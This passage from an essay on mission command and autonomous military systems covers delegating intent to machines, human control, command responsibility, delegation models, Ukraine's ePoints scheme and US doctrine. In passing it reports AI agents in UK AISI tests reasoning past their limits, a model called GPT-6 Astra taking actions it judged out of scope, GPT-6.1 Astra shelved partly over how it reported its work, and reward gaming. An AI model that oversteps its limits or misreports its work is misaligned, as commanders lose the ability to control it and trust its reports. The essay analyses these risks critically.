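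Hepworth and colleagues also use a different standard from Bunker's. Bunker asked whether a machine has the qualities a human subordinate brings, including a moral sense, while they ask whether it can fulfil each principle's purpose. They accept that a machine has no subjective understanding like a person's, so shared understanding would still get a "yes and no" by Bunker's standard.

That revised verdict is also the hardest to support. Later in the same chapter, Hepworth and colleagues write that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". It is therefore too early to say that machines meet the requirement for shared understanding.

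Both assessments answered yes on risk acceptance, which is probably too generous. A machine planner can calculate that a route carries a 10% chance of losing a vehicle, but somebody still has to decide whether that is tolerable. In Army doctrine, a subordinate who acts on incomplete information also risks his life or career, and a machine has nothing comparable at stake.

### The evacuation vehicle

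Hepworth and colleagues support their revised verdicts with a fictional case. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious. He needs surgery, but enemy air defences make air evacuation too dangerous. His commander decides to send him to the field hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle.

The commander gives the vehicle its mission aloud, and its software proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the vehicle. A second runs off-road under trees, and a third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the second and puts concealment ahead of speed. If the risk of detection rises above normal limits, the vehicle must report at once. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The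 vehicle repeats the plan back, as a soldier would in a backbrief.

On the way, the vehicle throws up more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey. That is within its limit, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It sends a second message that it is going ahead and takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

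The example is useful because it gives specific thresholds and messages. It also includes the most important step for mission command, in which the vehicle relaxes a limit because it cannot reach its commander and assesses that the purpose requires it. An officer who did this would be using disciplined initiative. But the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also reasoned their way past their limits, and a commander needs some way to distinguish disciplined initiative from that behaviour before the link fails.

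The fictional story shows what Hepworth and colleagues mean by disciplined initiative in a machine, but it isn't evidence that a machine can exercise it, because the story's writers decided that the detour would work. If the detour had taken the vehicle through a village and drawn fire onto the residents, the same reasoning would have looked like a malfunction.

### Control and command

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues report that most definitions share four elements: operators with training and clear information, the means and time for them to intervene, a predictable and reliable weapon, and a system of accountability that covers the weapon's whole life, from design to disposal. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement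 and control".

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that such control assumes machines with little autonomy and "a micro-management approach". Their 2026 proposal would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which the commander states an intent and the machine acts freely within it. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a different proposal, based on the documents in which patients set out their wishes for future medical care.

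They give three main reasons for the change. An enemy can jam or exploit the constant link that supervision requires. Waiting for an operator sacrifices the speed that makes armies want these machines. And armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command, whoever is at the controls. The first two reasons show that supervision has drawbacks, but not that an army can do without it. An army could decide not to use a weapon where it can't supervise it.

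The charge of micromanagement also does not apply to one influential account of control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, and neither requires anyone to watch the machine constantly.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. Suppose the brigade commander would delay her crossing to avoid trapping refugees. The vehicles at the river satisfy tracking if they would also wait when refugees are in the way and go ahead when the road is clear. A vehicle that stopped only because its battery was flat would not satisfy the condition.

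The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The staff officer who typed a value for *w*, the weight on civilian casualties, might not know how the planner uses it. The engineer who does know might never have considered a river crossing. Together they have the knowledge that tracing requires, but neither has enough of it alone.

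By this account, a machine that nobody is watching can be under meaningful control if it responds to the right reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for it. An operator with a joystick can lack such control, for example if nobody has told him what the machine does when it loses signal. Mission command already requires something close to tracking from a captain, who has to act on his commander's reasons when she isn't there. The conflict between control and command therefore comes mostly from one definition of control.

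Hepworth and colleagues summarize their position as "human command, AI-supported control". The commander keeps command and hands over part of the control, which someone who regards the machine as a tool could also accept. But Hepworth and colleagues also imagine a machine dividing its mission into parts and delegating them to other machines, which is part of a commander's job. They would give robots "the equivalent of a rank" to show what each is fit to do.

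### Commanding agents

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a major and cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, says the Pentagon should stop talking about "using" AI agents and that commanders should treat them as subordinates. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its autonomous weapons directive so that these systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires the ability to choose whether to follow a rule, which no tool has. The behavior of GPT-6 Astra gives him some support. It sometimes judged an action to be out of scope and took it anyway, which looks more like disobedience than malfunction.

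Nichols proposes that commanders qualify agents on the tasks of a particular mission, as they do with people. General measures of ability can hide strange gaps, so an officer who knew only an agent's average score could assign it a task it fails. He cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

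He would start with about six officers, each commanding a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical officer to certify the models. The units would do intelligence and cyber work but would not use physical force. They would record every model version, mission order and human intervention, and the tasks that agents gave each other.

Nichols's own experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement that look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it before resellers can. He concedes that this doesn't carry over to combat and that nobody audits him. His experience shows that one knowledgeable person can give agents a purpose and let them work towards it, but he is competing with resellers rather than an enemy army, and a bad purchase costs him only money.

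A person who receives authority becomes answerable for how they use it. In the most important part of his article, Nichols admits that when agents pass tasks to other agents, "answerability does not follow". A commander can take an agent off a mission, but the agent has no career to lose and cannot have a guilty mind in law.

People who regard machines as tools would not call them subordinates at all. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the elements of command. Software can make decisions, but it cannot bear responsibility, and nobody can lead it in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual similarly states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. In this view, a commander can let a machine control a route or the timing of a movement, as a pilot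 does with an autopilot, but she cannot delegate command to it.

Both sides want to stop officers from blaming the machine. Nichols thinks calling agents subordinates will help, because commanders are already responsible for what their subordinates do. His opponents could reply that the term gives a commander somebody else to blame. The word "tool" has a drawback too. People expect a tool to do what its user makes it do, so an officer who thinks of an agent that way may not ask it to explain how it interpreted the order.

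A military dog is a better comparison for an autonomous system than a rifle or a corporal. As Nichols notes, the U.S. Army calls its mine-detection dogs a specialised detection tool, yet it assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes treating people as "handlers" of autonomous and opaque AI systems. A handler learns what the dog can do, tests it on the job it will have, and stays answerable for the dog, which cannot itself be held to account.

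The comparison also carries a risk. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour the beacon it has the most data on. Soldiers start to treat it like the platoon's working dog. Unlike a dog's attachment to its handler, the vehicle's apparent attachment predicts very little about what it will do under fire, so soldiers who take it for loyalty may rely on the vehicle at the wrong moment.

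### Who answers for the machine

International law makes commanders liable for some crimes that their subordinates commit. In 1945, a U.S. military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a modern version of the rule. A commander is liable when forces under her effective control commit crimes because she failed to control them properly. She must also have known about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution.

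This doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a vehicle has neither in the legal sense, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors could still charge her directly if she sent the vehicles to the ford knowing that they would drive into the refugees. The case is harder if she acted honestly and a certified machine killed civilians anyway. Her country may owe compensation, but possibly no one has committed a crime.

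The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this gap in 2007 and considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. He argued that the programmers are not to blame if they warned users about the system's limits, or if the system acted autonomously in ways they could not predict. He thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because she does not control the choice, and senseless to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that fighting a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

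Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap, arguing that responsibility follows the chain of human decisions that ends in someone deploying the system. Nichols places responsibility on one person, the commander who fielded the agents, even for tasks the agents created themselves.

Whether it is fair to hold a commander responsible for an autonomous vehicle's accident depends on what she could have known. Suppose an evacuation vehicle took a detour through a village at speed and hit a child. If the commander knew from tests that the software relaxed its limits whenever the link failed, she accepted that risk and should answer for it. The same holds if the test results were in a file that she had time to read. But if no test had revealed the fault, she could not have foreseen the accident, and it would be unfair to punish her as a criminal.

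Few cases will be that clear, because a commander can foresee that a machine will sometimes fail without knowing when or how. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 13% chance of passing 200 trials without an error (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134), so a perfect record doesn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a commander who sends the system on 100 missions has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and she can't say afterwards that failure was unforeseeable. This assumes that the trials resembled the missions, which is doubtful in war. Knowing a general failure rate also probably wouldn't meet the Rome Statute's test, which concerns crimes that forces are committing or about to commit.

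Armed forces already hold commanders to a stricter standard than criminal courts do. A navy may relieve a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep, even if he gave sensible orders beforehand. The same approach would suit autonomous systems. A commander would always have to explain what the system did and could lose her post over it, but she could be imprisoned only if she were proved to be at fault. This would make someone answerable in nearly every case without treating her as if she had chosen the result.

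It would still be unfair to a commander who had no real choice. The one in the story had no aircraft available and relied on other people's certification of the vehicle. If that certification was careless, the people who signed it should be held accountable too. Hepworth and colleagues would base accountability on the military unit as a whole, which recognises how many people are involved but makes it easier for each of them to blame the others. Nichols's plan is clearer, because a named officer certifies each model and has to check it again whenever the commander retrains it. He also wants units to control their own models, since an agent that runs on a company's servers is under the company's control as well as the commander's. It would be hard to justify punishing her for what the model did after the company changed it overnight.

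### Whom soldiers will delegate to

A commander who must answer for a machine needs a reason to give it the task. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes using the seven principles to guide how commanders employ these weapons, with the commander as the ultimate decision-maker and trust as the main concern. He cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft", although those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Experience may build trust, but people who already liked drones may have chosen to work with them more. Most such drones are flown by a pilot on the ground, so the survey shows distrust of aircraft with no pilot on board more than distrust of software that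 makes decisions.

Who is in charge also seems to matter. Hepworth and colleagues report a 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which U.S. military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where the machines directed the humans. They also cite a 2011 meta-analysis, which found that people's trust in a robot depended more on its performance and other characteristics than on their own characteristics or surroundings. This finding supports Nichols's emphasis on testing agents at the job they will do.

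DARPA's In the Moment programme investigates whether shared values also increase trust. It concerns battlefield triage, in which medics with too many casualties decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics can disagree about these decisions, so there is often no correct answer to score a machine against. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defines trust for the programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

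DARPA (2022) planned to compare the decisions of an algorithm matched to attributes of human decision-making, a baseline algorithm without that information, and a human triage professional. Other triage professionals would read the decisions without knowing which came from a machine, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding the source is a strength of the design because it prevents a general dislike of machines from affecting the answers. However, saying that you would delegate is easier than doing it with a real casualty.

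British medics took part in related trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, according to Dstl. Defence Leaders reports that researchers first used desktop exercises to profile how each medic made decisions, and put the medics through simulated mass-casualty events.

The reported results favour matching. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that the company's matched systems outperformed baseline models in the programme's first phase and received higher trust ratings. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* presents the trust finding under the heading "Alignment Predicts Trust". Kitware built the systems it describes, so its claim needs independent confirmation. The trust finding is plausible, though, because people tend to trust those who decide as they would.

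That is also a reason for caution. A medic who wrongly neglects quiet patients may be willing to delegate to a system that neglects them too. Shattuck and Woods's experiment had a similar weakness, because it took the commander's answer as the standard. A human subordinate who sees things differently can sometimes catch a commander's mistake, and a system matched closely to the commander is less likely to do so.

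It is also unclear whose values a triage system should match, since the medic, the commander and the casualty may want different things. Among the possible uses, McVay lists decision support for patient advocates that builds a patient's own treatment priorities into the medical decisions.

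## Who makes the decisions once intent is set in advance

People have to choose the values a triage system applies, and the same is true of the machine company at the river. In a human company, the captain decides on the spot how long to hold up the brigade for the refugees on the road, and he never has to put a number on it. When machines replace his company, several people share that decision. Most of them are far from the river, and some finished their part months before.

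### The people who set the weight

The weight on civilian casualties is the part of a configuration closest to the captain's judgment. A senior commander would probably have the final say over it, since it applies to the whole force. But few generals think in points per casualty, so a staff officer would propose a value, and the general would approve it after seeing how the planner behaves in simulated crossings. Whoever picks the simulations therefore influences the weight, because a low one will look harmless if none of them involves refugees.

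A military lawyer would review the weight the system gives to civilian harm. The legal test of excessive civilian harm applies to a particular attack, so the lawyer can't apply it to attacks nobody has planned yet. She can insist on a minimum weight or list the cases that a person must decide. Testers then decide how often the system may be wrong. If they pass a planner that undercounts the people on a road in 5% of trials, they have accepted that risk on behalf of the people there.

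Engineers decide what a commander's numerical weights measure. Suppose a general approves a weight of 6 per casualty, meaning anyone killed or wounded, but the engineer's software counts only deaths. If one casualty in three dies, the software in effect gives each casualty a weight of 2, even though the screen still shows 6 and nobody has disobeyed an order.

The vendor that supplies a language model also makes some of the decisions. How it trains the model affects whether an agent puts a refugee's safety ahead of a deadline when the configuration doesn't cover the case, and a software update can change that priority. The vendor may also restrict what the armed forces do with the model. The Canadian think tank CIGI, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, traces accountability back to the choice of training data, the assumptions in the algorithms and the testing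 before deployment.

Deciding early has advantages. A staff can take weeks, consult a lawyer and run hundreds of simulations, while the captain is tired and short of time. The number the staff sets is also on record for others to audit, but nobody can audit what a captain was thinking. Refugees would get the same consideration whichever company they met.

However, staff who set the weight in advance cannot see what the captain sees. He might notice that the families have handcarts and could clear the road in ten minutes, or that some are hospital patients and could not. He can also change his mind when the first cart overturns. The weight stays the same until someone with the authority to change it learns that it is wrong. A weight that a general accepted for one desperate crossing might still be in the software for next week's supply run. Because the whole force shares the weight, setting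 it too low endangers people on every road the force uses, whereas a captain who cares too little about refugees endangers people on only one.

### When delegation pays

Economists have a simple model for estimating the value of the captain's view of the road. In it, a principal, here the commander, must either decide with little information or leave the decision to a better-informed agent whose preferences differ from hers. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that she does better to delegate than to ask the agent for information and decide herself, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) credits an earlier version of Dessein's paper with the general result and works through a standard example with numbers. Ottaviani's paper is about financial advisers and their customers,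 but the mathematics also applies to the decision at the ford.

Let *x* be the right length of time to hold the brigade for the refugees, by the commander's own standards, on a scale from 0 (don't wait at all) to 1 (wait until the road is empty). The captain can see *x*, but the commander can't and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her loss is the square of the difference between the actual hold and *x*, so a large mistake is much worse than a small one.

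If she fixes the hold in advance, her best choice is the middle of the scale, and her average loss is:

∫₀¹ (*x* − ½)² d*x* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Now suppose she leaves the decision to the captain, who has met the refugees and would always wait longer than she would by an amount *b*, his bias. He chooses *x* + *b*, and she loses *b*² at every river. Delegation serves her better than the best fixed order when *b*² is below 1/12, so when *b* is below 1/(2√3), or about 0.29 of the whole scale.

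She could also ask him what he sees and then decide, but she knows he has a reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, she can learn from him at most whether the right hold is above or below 0.3. Once the bias reaches 0.25, she can believe nothing he tells her and is back to guessing. This is a bleak view of officers, and the trust that mission command demands is supposed to prevent such exaggeration, but the model shows what happens without that trust.

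Her best option is to delegate with a limit, letting the captain choose any hold up to 1 − *b*. This stops him from choosing too high a hold at the top of the scale. Her loss then falls to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ for any bias up to 0.5.

| Captain's bias *b* | Fixed order | Ask, then decide | Delegate | Delegate with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
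| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The limit hardly matters when the bias is small, which supports the old advice to tell good subordinates as little as possible about method. It matters a lot when the bias is larger, and at a bias of 0.3, a captain with a free hand does slightly worse than one following a fixed order, while a captain with a limit does considerably better than the one following the fixed order.

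"Bias" in this model means only that the captain differs from his commander. He may be right about the refugees, but his extra patience would still count as a loss in the model.

### A machine in the captain's place

A machine's bias comes from encoding error, the gap between what the commander meant and what someone entered, rather than from career concerns or sympathy for the people on the road. A planner that counts only deaths will hold the brigade too briefly at one river after another, much as a callous captain would.

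The machine's estimate of the road may also be less accurate than the captain's. If its estimate of *x* is off by a random amount with variance *v*, the commander's average loss is roughly *b*² + *v*. With a captain who has a bias of 0.2 and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, her average loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With a machine that has a bias of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, it is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025, half as much. These figures are invented, but they show how a machine with less accurate estimates can be the better delegate if its configuration is close to what she wants. A commander who believes her staff have configured it well therefore has a reason to give it a great deal of freedom at the river.

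The same reasoning supports giving the officers in between less freedom. Orders from a division pass through a brigade and a battalion before they reach a company, and each officer interprets them. Suppose the brigade commander, the battalion commander and the captain each add 0.1 to the order's lean towards waiting. By the time the order reaches the river, the lean is 0.3 and the loss is 0.09, which is worse than under a fixed order from the top. If the division commander instead writes directly into the machine's configuration, with an encoding error of 0.1, the loss is 0.01. The machine then freely chooses the route and timing, and the brigade and battalion commanders no longer have a say in how much weight to give the refugees.

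That conclusion depends on assumptions that favour the general. If the officers lean in different directions, much of their bias cancels out. The model also leaves out what these officers know, because it puts all the information at the bottom of the chain. The brigade commander may know that the reserves have halted, and the battalion commander may know that a second road is clear. A general who writes intent that bypasses them avoids their distortions but also loses that knowledge.

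Encoding error is also harder to manage than a captain's bias, because the commander may not know it exists. The limit in the table works only if she knows which way her subordinate is biased. If the planner already waits too little, setting a maximum on how long the vehicles may wait has no effect, and she needed to set a minimum instead.

An encoding error can also vary from one decision to the next. A planner might choose the perfect hold at 19 rivers out of 20, then miss it by 0.8 at the twentieth, where the people on the road are in a category nobody defined. Its average loss is 0.64/20 = 0.032, the same as that of a captain with a constant bias of about 0.18. Judged by average loss, the commander should still delegate. But she would notice the captain's bias within a few exercises, while she could watch a dozen of the planner's crossings without seeing an error.

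Another common safeguard is the right to approve or reject a plan. Dessein found that keeping this veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because subordinates adjust their proposals to what they expect will be approved. A planner that reports honestly wouldn't do this, so requiring approval for its plans should only add delay. This is less clear for language-model agents, given that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its own work.

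### Whether AI centralises command

The best-known argument that AI will spread judgment through an army comes from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), in which the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay hold that AI makes people more important in war. They treat machine learning as cheap prediction, where prediction means filling in missing information. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable, and prediction needs good data and clear judgment about what matters. In their example from *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, an AI can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. Similarly, an AI could predict how many people are likely to be hurt at the ford, but a person would have to judge how much that should count.

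Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, see pressure both to centralise decisions and to decentralise them. If someone can specify in advance which action to take under which conditions, one judgment covers many cases, and leaders have an incentive to make it at the top. When cases vary in ways nobody can list, someone has to judge each one, which pushes decisions to lower levels. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

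In "Prediction and Judgment", Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay sort military tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgment is. Logistics suits automation because it has plentiful data and clear goals. Strategy and command have neither, so they stay with people. Automation is dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are poor, as when a weapon fires on civilians by mistake. A planner with a precise weight for refugees but a bad count of them belongs in the same group. Because Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most combat to involve poor data and difficult judgment, they think junior personnel will carry more of the burden. Future corporals will have to assess an AI's predictions and be able to reprogram it when something unforeseen happens.

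This is a good account of where judgment works best, but armies may not put it there. A staff officer can enter a weight for a judgment that nobody could make in advance, and the software will still run. An army can therefore centralise judgments that Goldfarb and Lindsay think should stay local, and it may not find out until a case like the refugees comes up. Their corporal also needs permission to change the configuration, since she can't use her reprogramming skill if it is locked.

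Their argument also predates current language-model agents, which fill gaps in their orders on their own. When an agent fills in a missing priority, that priority comes from the model's training, not from the corporal or anyone in her chain of command.

Benjamin Jensen and Major General Jake Kwon are more optimistic about giving intent to machines. They argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that algorithms augment mission command without replacing it. If a soldier and an algorithm shared enough reference points, the soldier could give a swarm its objective, wider purpose and limits, and get back an estimate of the odds of success. They want the Army to build a "living inventory" of these reference points from its exercises, war games and classes, and to let soldiers reprogram systems at the front as the enemy adapts.

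In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the inventory would be an attempt to store implicit intent as data. It might help a machine interpret a lieutenant's orders. But somebody has to choose which exercises go in and which decisions count as good, and if the whole Army shares one inventory, that person influences every unit that uses it. A lieutenant could give her orders freely, and the machines could still interpret them according to the school's preferences instead of hers.

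*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a U.S. Army War College monograph, describes a shift in what people do more than in their rank. Staffs used to gather reports and assemble the picture by hand. With AI, machines sort the data, flag anomalies and suggest explanations, while people interpret the result, judge the risk and decide how to act. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report on the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support element did with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War.

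In Pfaff's account, commanders still make the decision, but AI affects what they see, notice and find plausible. This takes judgment away from them more subtly than a general making the decision for them. If the screen labels the road to the ford "obstructed" when 300 people, many of them children, are on it, the officer reading it sees only a traffic problem, and whoever designed the labels has already made part of her decision. Pfaff also warns against relying on a system's record alone, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern.

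Others expect senior officers to take more control of lower-level decisions. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a forecast circulating by the 1990s, that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command", and a later warning about the "micromanagement of warfare". The historical case for this view is strong. Prussian generals delegated largely because nobody could direct their armies from one place. That reason weakens if sensors and software make central direction possible again, as it did when commanders used radios and helicopters in Vietnam.

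The article is less pessimistic. It argues that commanders should adjust the degree of centralisation to each mission, and suggests that Western armies, which habitually delegate, are well placed to use AI to empower junior leaders. It also expects those leaders to be prone to automation bias, the tendency of people under pressure to follow a computer's recommendation without checking it. A headquarters that chose the recommending software could then direct its lieutenants without sending them orders.

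These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they are often talking about different decisions. A lieutenant with a dozen machines may make more choices in a day than her predecessors made in a week. She decides which sensor to believe, which vehicle to risk and when to override a route. Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right that this work will grow and that armies will underestimate how hard it is. But the lieutenant could make all these choices without any say in how heavily the machines are set to weigh civilian harm. Counting the decisions people make at each level therefore won't show whether command has become more centralised. It would be more useful to find out who can change which parts of the configuration during a mission.

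### Points for targets in Ukraine

Ukraine steers hundreds of units centrally by changing how many points they earn for strikes, although people, not autonomous systems, run these units. Under the "ePoints" scheme, units confirm strikes with drone video and spend their points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online store called Brave1 Market. By April 2026, about 95% of drone units had joined, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). They had ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias, roughly $320 million, since the start of the year. The state also supplies weapons centrally, so a unit with no points still gets some.

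In November 2026, Ukraine's National Guard valued the 1.7 million points its units had accumulated at $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That is about $115 per point.

The defence ministry changes the rewards to match its priorities. Around October 2025 it raised the points for killing or seriously wounding a Russian soldier. In January 2026 it planned to vary the reward with the distance of the strike, to get units to cut Russian supply lines and hit drone crews, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). It has also introduced a multiplier for new ways of using uncrewed systems, which UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* says is meant to find effective tactics and spread them quickly.

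Part of this is close to mission command. The ministry says what it values, and units choose their own methods and much of their own equipment. But a brigade commander might once have used knowledge of the local front to choose between targeting an infantryman and a supply truck, and now Kyiv sets a value for each. The commander can ignore those values, but will then have fewer drones next month.

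It is harder to establish whether changing the reward changed what units attacked. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in April that the higher reward for enemy personnel had "paid off", pointing to more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March. That was up from a monthly average of 20,000 in 2025, when the ministry's total was about 240,000. But strikes on everything else rose faster. Ukrainian drones hit about 820,000 targets in 2025, or 68,000 a month, and 151,200 in March. Soldiers made up about 29% of the targets in 2025 and at most 23% in March. The comparison is rough because the ministry had added new kinds of operation to the scheme in the meantime, and the last months of 2025 already included the higher reward. Still, the figures are at least as consistent with a force that had more drones and hit more of everything as with one that had shifted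 its attention to infantry.

Video confirmation makes it harder to claim a strike that never happened, but it does less to discourage crews from choosing targets that earn high rewards and are easy to film. A crew that keeps a road closed for a week by patrolling it may have less to show on video than a crew that hits one truck. Any scheme of this kind invites such behaviour, as with the boat-racing system that circled for points, but a possible incentive doesn't show that Ukrainian units have acted on it.

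The rewards may eventually influence which targets machines choose. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that Ukraine uses the verified strike videos to train AI models. If crews film more of the targets that earn the most points, those targets will be overrepresented in the training data, and a model could learn the ministry's 2026 priorities without anyone programming them in. A drone pilot who thinks the points are wrong for his stretch of the front can pass up a target, but an automated planner maximising the same points would do so only if somebody had given it another reason to.

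### American doctrine and the new command

US military doctrine has begun to include a shift from humans making decisions to humans supervising them. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised publication on joint targeting, the process US forces use to choose what to strike. The publication is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the publication, humans initiate the action in current practice. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

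When an officer must initiate each strike, none happens until she acts, whereas a system she only monitors will strike unless she intervenes. If she sees 20 proposed strikes in ten minutes, she has 30 seconds for each, so most of what she would have weighed must already be in the configuration. She mainly contributes by noticing exceptions. The captain would then apply her judgment about the refugees only if she noticed them.

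The publication also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and states in an appendix that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever tools they use. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, although the Joint Staff said the changes had taken several years of work.

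A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement and the new chapter can both be accurate, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. The quoted passages specify who is responsible for a strike, but not who sets the thresholds that determine which strikes the AI would start.

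Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, along with Project Agincourt, the effort to prepare for it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his promise to distribute "decisions and dollars closer to frontline units". In context, these are decisions about what to buy. He wants operators, engineers and companies to develop systems together in rapid cycles and test them in exercises and, where possible, in combat.

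The founding memorandum is two pages long and concerns organisation and acquisition. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, lists its provisions on manpower, budget, new military careers and the authority to buy equipment, and its target date of 1 October 2027. The new command would support the regional commands that run operations, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East. The National Law Review also lists investment priorities, force structure and a new acquisition process. Neither account mentions any rule on who sets the objectives, weights or thresholds of a system on a mission.

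The command is still a proposal. According to The National Law Review, the president could create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing, which would give that command some say in the standards for passing.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on a letter of 19 October from the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser. They want each regional commander to choose a mix of systems to suit the theatre, since the Pacific and Europe have different needs. That decentralises the choice of machines, but a commander in Europe who picked her own vehicles could still receive them with the weight given to civilian casualties fixed before delivery.

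West and Strasiser also wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Whoever designs the competitions will therefore help determine how those systems weigh speed against other goals. If the judges at a river-crossing trial score only speed and vehicles lost, a planner that waits for refugees will score lower than one that doesn't, and the Pentagon will buy the faster one.

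## What a commander gains when subordinates cannot refuse

The brigade commander needed the captain's judgment at the river. She also could not cross without him and his soldiers, so in practice she needed their consent. Commanders seldom notice this dependence when their orders are lawful and sensible, because nearly everyone complies. It matters much more when an order is criminal or has a purpose the commander would rather not state.

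A general who wants to stop a parliament from voting needs staff officers to plan the operation, company commanders to lead it, and drivers, signallers and clerks to support it. Any of them may doubt his reasons, ask for the order in writing, take an extra hour to find vehicles, telephone a journalist or refuse outright. Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but the quieter kinds of resistance take less courage and are harder to punish.

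Mission command makes it harder for a general to have his troops keep legislators out of parliament, because an order written in that style has to give a reason. He could issue a detailed order that gives none, or he could invent a reason, such as that a mob is marching on parliament. Either way, the officer at the roadblock will see that he is turning back legislators. An officer who believes the invented reason may also use his initiative to serve it, perhaps by escorting the legislators safely into the building.

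A plan gets harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, a plan known to ten people has about a 40% chance of leaking (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). With three people, the chance is about 14%. A general who uses autonomous vehicles as roadblocks might need only a few people to configure and launch them.

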